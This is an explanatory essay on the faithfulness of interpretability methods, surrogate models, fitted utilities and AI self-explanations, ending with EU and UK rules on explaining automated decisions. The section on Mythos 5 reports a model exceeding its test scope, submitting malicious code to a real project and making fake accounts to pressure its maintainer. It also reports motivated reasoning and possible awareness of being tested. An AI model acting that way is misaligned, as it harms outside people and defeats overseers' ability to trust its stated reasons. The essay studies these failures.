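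These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit with an unnecessary neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, as in the pair-comparing network. Many interpretations also differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and two of them differ only in the final gate. With A and B as the gate's inputs, one interpretation reads the gate as "not A" and the other as "B and not A." These disagree only when A and B are both 0, which no input to the network causes. An experimenter could try to decide between them by forcing both neurons into their 0 ranges.

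Other interpretations in the list differ in the cutoff between 0 and 1. One neuron has three activation levels, depending on whether the input contains no ones, one or two. With a low cutoff, the neuron looks like a "not both" gate, and with a high cutoff, it looks like a "neither" gate. It would be more accurate to say that the neuron counts ones.

The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, since they passed intervention tests and some belong to different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest accepting several explanations if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

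### Maps that fit any algorithm

A large network rarely dedicates neurons to a single variable. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert back with the inverse of φ, and let the network continue. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. It normally restricts φ to rotations or similar linear maps.

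The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Each layer's activations are different for every input.
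3. At each layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, under the second assumption φ can identify the input from the activations, and under the third its inverse can supply activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. The pair-comparing network violates the second assumption because its first layer is the same for 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, which is why the rival algorithm could be ruled out. Language models discard much less information about their input. Sutter and colleagues show that, if rounding is ignored, the second assumption almost surely holds before training for transformers, the usual design for language models.

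The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and that map may work by memorising every case. To see whether training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues measured interchange accuracy on examples not used for fitting. On a version of the pair-comparing task with lists of numbers as inputs, non-linear maps reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's middle step was to work out the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger of the four sizes shown had learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on all four sizes even before the models were trained. In the pair-comparing task, however, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps,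 apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough.

Restricting the map φ to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training. A random network is therefore a useful control, much like Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes. If a map does equally well on a random network, its accuracy is not evidence about what the trained network computes.

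Networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't remove every false positive. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less flexible, but they failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map. Choosing a kind of map therefore means assuming something about how the network stores information, and high interchange accuracy can't justify that assumption by itself.

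### Simplified attention and unfamiliar brackets

Researchers had already found a similar problem when simplifying a network's activations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), small language models learned to close brackets in the right order. Their training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

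The model's attention compares lists of numbers called keys and queries. The researchers compressed these lists, keeping only the directions in which they varied most, and ran the model on the result. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The compressed lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new cases.

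A different simplification erred in the other direction. The researchers made the model attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on everything except brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone using it to predict the original's failures would have expected too few.

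Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in models of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to help copy earlier words, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. New inputs therefore reveal a gap only if the original model uses what the simplification removed.

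### Replacing part of a language model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing circuits. The method uses a replacement model, a more interpretable network trained to reproduce the outputs of parts of the original. It replaces the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the activations at each word separately, between the attention steps. Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because they often respond to many unrelated things.

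The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, each read the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS

where y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's version, and the sum runs over the layers. S is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. Only a few features are then active at once, which makes it easier to say what each one responds to.

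The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at a time, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an error of 21.7%. Errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once. In the small model, the replacement then agreed with the original on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) for about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out any whose next token the original predicted with high confidence.

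To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed error term and keep the original model's attention patterns. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with useless features would match equally well, with larger error terms.

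Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and test the features by intervening on the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, their method shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the idea of separate paths. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain the results of both interventions, however. It would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, and 6 + 6 predicts 92.

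They also ran broader tests on the small model. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ones the local model implied. They then made the same change to the activations in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the two models' activations had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew over later layers.

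The interventions are a weaker test than they appear. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the prediction, so the interventions mainly test whether the later effects match. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. They often had to push features well below zero to alter the answer. The results support claims that a group of features pushes the output in a certain direction, but they give weaker support to a complete diagram of the computation.

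The method also doesn't explain attention. Haiku correctly chose B, 1945, when asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended. The diagram traced the answer to a feature that was active on option B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

### A substitute that memorises

Even a perfect reconstruction can come from the wrong computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer computes ρ(x) + ρ(−x) for each number x separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, in the data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer, although the original layer processes the list like any other.

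The sparsity penalty causes this, because memorising the repeated list takes one active feature instead of the three that the original method needs. Olah found that memorising features appeared when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty was high enough.

In a simplified version, the original layer returns any three numbers unchanged if they are all zero or positive. A substitute could use a memorising feature, m = ρ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and three ordinary features such as f₁ = ρ(x₁ − x₂ − x₃). The substitute's first output is f₁ + m, and the other two follow the same pattern.

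| Input | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the training data contained only the repeated list and lists with at most one number above zero, the substitute would make no errors on it. Small changes to the input would still distinguish it from the original. Lowering the second number in 1, 1, 1 to 0.9 changes only the second output of the original, but changes all three outputs of the substitute to 0.9.

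Olah's proposed remedy uses the same difference by adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where a neuron often contributes to several unrelated features.

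### A substitute that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer checks whether both are true. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

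The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Blocking the results of the XORs from reaching the second layer destroys the answer in the original network, but according to the transcoder's diagram it should make no difference. Training a separate transcoder on each layer's outputs did recover the second step.

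The training objective favours the shortcut because having an active feature contribute to another layer adds less to the sparsity penalty than using a separate feature. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's contributions to all layers. Two contributions of length 1 from the same feature have a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features would count as 2.

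Nobody knows the true circuit of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2, a small Google model, completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell." The cross-layer version suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, while the per-layer version suggested that it combined some memorisation with general features for lists of verbs.

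Interventions support the per-layer account. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. But the researchers accept that the per-layer version could be the one showing structure the model doesn't have, and Olah's toy model shows that a single-layer transcoder can also be unfaithful.

One reader of the work replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. This argument is close to Hoffman's defence of his equations, and it would be enough if researchers could test every kind of input that mattered, but they often want a circuit because they can't. A transcoder that turns every calculation into a lookup table would hide whether the model had memorised the answers or worked them out.

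### Rival explanations and compatible ones

Two explanations of a network can differ without contradicting each other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Comparing x₁ with x₂ is not equivalent to comparing x₁ with x₃, since the pair-comparing network implements only the first, and the two are rival explanations of that network. Its four circuits, however, all support the same account of how it handles inputs of 0 and 1.

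Two explanations can also be compatible without being equivalent if one is a more detailed version of the other. "It sorts the list" and "it sorts the list in ascending order" can both be true of a network, although some networks fit only the first description.

Sun and Toneva devised an approximate test because nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation. The test doesn't require knowing what the interpretation is. They make a family of variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. Then they check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own family or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, both results should be about equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If variants always resemble their own family more, the score is 0.

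They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also seems to reflect partial similarity.

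On the task of naming a recipient, pairs of one Pythia and one GPT-2 model scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply their interpretation to one many times larger.

But the method must start from a correct circuit, or the variants may not share an interpretation. It also measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's, so it could miss other kinds of differences. A high score means that this measure did not distinguish the models, which is a stricter version of finding that their outputs agree. The list-checking task provides the only direct check against known algorithms.

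## Values and reasons inferred from what an AI system does and says

Tracing a circuit takes access to a network's internals and a lot of work, and may still not show what the system is trying to achieve. Researchers therefore often use behavioral proxies, measures of behavior that they treat as evidence about an inner property such as a value or goal. They can fit a set of preferences to an AI system's choices or ask the system to explain itself. Psychologists collected the same two kinds of evidence about clinicians.

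### Fitting a utility function to choices

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted one to each of 23 language models. They put together 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The order of the options can affect the answer, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the results. For each pair they asked about, this gave them a probability that the model would choose one event over the other.

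They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ(x), with a variance of σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose x over y and y over z 84% of the time each, and x over z 98% of the time. If it usually chose z over x instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities could fit them.

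In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed such a circle. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense."

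Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues reported were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, although the researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

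### What a good fit leaves open

A system that scores each outcome separately and picks the higher score will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The score could measure how much the system values the outcome, how pleasant the description sounds, or how likely a typical writer would be to prefer it. In all three cases, a utility function would fit the choices very well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and suggested that overlapping training data was the reason. This finding is equally consistent with models acquiring values from text and with models learning to predict which answer people would give.

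The open-ended questions are better evidence than the fit, because they test whether the utilities predict answers in a different format. But the answers are still only stated preferences, not actions.

The question format can also affect the result. A model that answered "A" every time would choose each event half the time once the researchers pooled the two orders, so it would look like a model with no preferences. The format also has no option for rating two outcomes as equal, so any slight tendency towards one will count as a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested a related kind of evaluation, which uses survey questions to measure a model's cultural values. They reported in 2025 that the results were highly unstable when they changed how they presented the questions.

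The exchange rates between lives need a further assumption. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here *a* measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. Suppose a model chooses one life in country X over one life in country Y 59% of the time. With the same variances as before, the two values of *b* differ by 0.23. If *a* is 1 for both countries, one life in X is worth 1.26 lives in Y. If *a* is 0.1, it is worth 10 lives in Y. A ratio of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight preference in a model that hardly responds to numbers. The second case would also be a defect, but it would be odd to describe it as valuing some people ten times as much as others.

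Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country over people from another when asked directly. They treat the fitted utilities as revealing values that the denial hides. The disagreement between the denial and the utilities could also mean that the model has no single attitude that both kinds of question measure.

### One policy, many goals

Knowing what an agent would do in every situation isn't enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a goal and a decision procedure that turns the goal into a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. They prove that for any policy and any goal, some decision procedure turns that goal into that policy.

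Suppose a chess player moves a queen to a square where a bishop can take it. At least three explanations fit:

| Goal | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| To make exactly this move | Do whatever best serves the goal |
| To avoid exactly this move | Do whatever serves the goal worst |
| None | Make this move regardless of any goal |

A spectator would reject all three explanations in the table and say that the player wants to win but overlooked the bishop. Watching more games would not rule out the three explanations, because each can be extended to fit every move the player makes.

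It is tempting to reply that the spectator's explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the procedure, and argue that by this standard the odd explanations do at least as well:

1. Applying a procedure to a goal produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
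2. The explanations in the table are barely longer than that. For the third, a program only has to state the policy and ignore the goal.
3. The spectator's explanation must also specify what the player tends to overlook and when, which probably makes it longer.
4. Reversing both the goal and the procedure, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish someone's real goal from its opposite.

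The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how complicated human biases are. The other steps assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a goal take little code. This assumption seems mild, though someone could invent a language in which the spectator's explanation is the shortest.

The equation that Mazeika and colleagues used assumes that the system chooses the outcome with the higher utility, apart from some noise. A model that reversed the sign of every utility and assumed the system chooses the lower one would predict the same probabilities, so the good fit is no evidence that the system decides by picking the higher utility.

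This makes no difference when predicting the next choice, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to predict what it would do if it became better at planning. For example, software designed as if the first row of the table were true would help the chess player lose the queen.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions are about people, so they may be less reliable for a language model, which makes different mistakes. Evidence from a network's internals could also help, since the proof concerns only behaviour.

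### Asking a model for its weights

Asking people how they decide can provide evidence that their choices don't, but their answers need checking. Hoffman could check his judges' 100-point weightings only against a regression, and where the two disagreed, either might have been wrong. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, but the researchers chose the weights.

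Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. One of them, Macbeth, was choosing a condo. The options in each kind of choice differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

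To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and fitted weights to those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These are the correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights and the weights the researchers had chosen | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights and fitted weights | .54 | .50 |
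| The same, after training in accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Reports by the original models and fitted weights | .10 | −.01 |

The last row makes it unlikely that the trained models were guessing what most buyers want. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the fitted weights, as Hoffman had done, because a model might not have learned the intended weights exactly. They knew the intended weights, so they could check the regression. The fitted weights matched the intended ones well but not perfectly, and some of the difference may be noise from fitting to only 50 choices. Even if all of it were noise, correcting for it would raise the .54 for GPT-4o only to about .64. So errors in the regression can't explain most of the inaccuracy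 in the reports, a possibility Hoffman couldn't rule out.

To train the models to report accurately, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They then asked about new decision-makers whose preferences they had never trained into the models. The reporting training made these reports more accurate too, raising the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because most of the preferences that people want to know about were never deliberately trained into a model. However, some of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

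These experiments show that a model can report roughly how much each attribute affects its choices, but not that it reports the steps it takes to choose. The known weights describe the rule that produced the training examples, and a network could learn to imitate that rule's choices without computing a weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that the models may not have been introspecting. Training them to make certain choices may also have made them likely to give matching descriptions of themselves.

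### Carrying the one

A model can misdescribe the steps it took. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. Using circuit tracing, the researchers had found that the model instead used separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and its last digit.

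The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry comes mainly from the traced paths. Disrupting the last-digit path changed the answer to 98, but the schoolbook method could also give 98 if it got the last digit wrong. If the tracing is right, a likely reason Haiku's explanation doesn't match its method is that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by being trained to predict correct answers.

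Haiku gave that explanation after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text can be part of the process, because the model reads it while producing the answer, but it can still misrepresent how the model got there.

In another case, the Anthropic researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't work out such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as though it had calculated this, but the tracing suggested that it had divided 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, made 0.8 less likely. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the steps Haiku wrote matched those the researchers found inside the model.

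### How often written reasoning omits a cause

Researchers can test written reasoning on a larger scale without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

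These rates aren't representative of written reasoning in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, were much more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the study used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes before answering may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user.

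Hints are artificial, and a model might have reasons not to mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and justify each answer differently. At least one justification must be wrong, and something other than the facts about the rivers is probably driving the answers. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

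Researchers can also change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rephrasing it, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they insert a mistake into one step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The hint test can't establish this because it only checks whether the reasoning omits one cause that the researchers already know about. Reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

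### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and tested how well it could break into a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

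During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its written reasoning therefore suggested that it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access.

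Models on long tasks periodically replace their record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then started the model from the same summary and either let it continue the task or asked it questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

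After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The size of this gap depends partly on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all made by Anthropic.

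A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks, unless Mythos 5 had different beliefs when it was working and when it was answering questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it used motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it noticed that the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested.

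That pattern is hard to explain as random error, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. A simpler explanation for some of the attacks is that the model may not have considered harm until it was asked whether the attack would harm someone. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model's answer may therefore describe a judgment that played no part in its actions.

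Behaviour in tests can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios like the original test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for the later Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The lower rates may reflect better values, but they may also be partly due to the newer models being better at recognising when researchers are testing them.

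### Explanations that help with prediction

Some evidence also supports self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would answer about a related case. If the predictions are better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information about how the first model behaves. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study. The self-explanations also seemed to draw on information that an outside observer didn't have.

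Testing whether an explanation helps predict a system's answers requires comparing predictions made with and without it, because a predictor can often guess the answer from the case alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with both people and language models as predictors, since an explanation that helps a language model might not help the person who has to rely on it.

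Such results are a good reason not to dismiss self-explanations as invention. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can improve predictions while describing the wrong process. Haiku's story about carrying the one would help someone predict its answers to other sums, provided that Haiku usually gets them right. An explanation can also draw on information that outsiders lack and still be wrong about the process. Plunkett and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could. They note that a model could do this by working out the answer and reporting on it, without knowing how it reached that answer.

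An explanation of the wrong process may be good enough for someone who only needs predictions, as Hoffman thought his equations were. But the heart disease test uses an explanation of one answer to predict another answer. In AISI's replays, the aim was to predict what a model would do in the middle of a long task, and its answers were a poor guide to that. Anyone who relied on them would have expected Mythos 5 to leave the maintainer alone.

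## What a matching model can certify

Mythos 5's answers predicted its actions poorly, though they might still predict how it would answer similar questions. Whether a match is good enough depends on the claim it is meant to support. The table covers five claims that people support with explanations and matching models.

| Claim | What agreement between outputs shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
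| The model gives the same outputs as the system on similar cases | Direct support, if the tested cases are a fair sample | Separate results for small groups, whose errors an average can hide |
| Changing a particular input would change the decision | Very little, unless the tests include that change | The system's own output for the same case with only that input changed |
| The model will still match in new conditions | Very little about inputs on which rival models disagree | Tests in the new conditions, or knowledge of the process and a reason to expect it to stay the same |
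| The system made a decision for the stated reason | The stated reason is one of several that would lead to that decision | The actual calculation, or interventions that rule out the other reasons |
| The system has no hidden mechanism | At most, that no such mechanism caused a mismatch in the tested cases | A search of the system's internals or development records, and evidence that the search would have found the mechanism |

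Even the claim about similar cases has limits. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a system on all of 300 randomly chosen cases. If it disagreed on 1% of cases overall, the chance of 300 matches would be .99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an analyst can be fairly confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 1%. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that still allows up to about 1,000 disagreements, which could all involve applicants from one small group.

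An analyst who uses interventions can also miss the reason for a decision. The lender with two cutoffs of 0.5 rejects an applicant who scores 0.45 and 0.40. Either score is enough for a rejection, so raising just one of them to 0.9 doesn't change the decision. An analyst who changes one input at a time might therefore conclude that neither score mattered. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would have to raise both scores together or read the lender's rule.

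Hidden mechanisms are the hardest to rule out, because one may affect very few inputs. Suppose the lender's software also approves anyone whose application number ends in a particular eight-digit sequence. A million random applications would have only about a 1% chance of including such a number. Someone who could read the program might find the relevant line in minutes, but a neural network has no line of code that states such a rule.

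### The procedure "actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered what a company must tell someone about the reasons for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score.

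Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. When CK tried to get that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

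That check would test fidelity. If the disclosed formula didn't reproduce the listed scores, CK would know it was wrong, but even if it did, Dun & Bradstreet might still have calculated the scores in another way.

The CJEU asked for something different from the expert's list. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step fails for the same reason. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

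The Court did not rule on surrogates, but the words "actually applied" count against them. A sum rule that an analyst has fitted to a lender's decisions is not the procedure the lender applied, however well it matches them. The wording does allow simplification. "We reject anyone who scores below 0.5 on either test" omits a lot about how the software works but describes the lender's real rule. A company could use a surrogate to help find such a description, but it would then have to check the description against its own system.

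A company can follow the Court's suggestion about different data without a surrogate, by changing the data and running its own system again. It would then avoid telling a rejected applicant to raise the wrong score, the mistake it would make by relying on the sum rule. But this would only partly satisfy the Court's main requirement, because two different procedures can respond identically to every change in the data, as Hoffman's two formulas do whenever X + Y is zero or more.

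Under a CJEU ruling quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, a person can require a company to explain how it used their data to reach "a specific result, such as a credit profile." Companies often object that explaining a score would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU requires these companies to give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A court that has the formula could also check whether a plain-language explanation is true, which the person receiving it usually can't do.

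The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is more accepting of surrogates in its guidance. It calls them "imperfect approximations" and warns against relying on them too much, but suggests fidelity, which it defines as a reliable and accurate approximation of the system's behaviour, as a suitable main goal for explaining an opaque system. In its checklist, however, it asks organisations for a close approximation of "the logic behind" that behaviour, which is closer to faithfulness. An organisation that measured only agreement between outputs could wrongly believe it had approximated the logic too.

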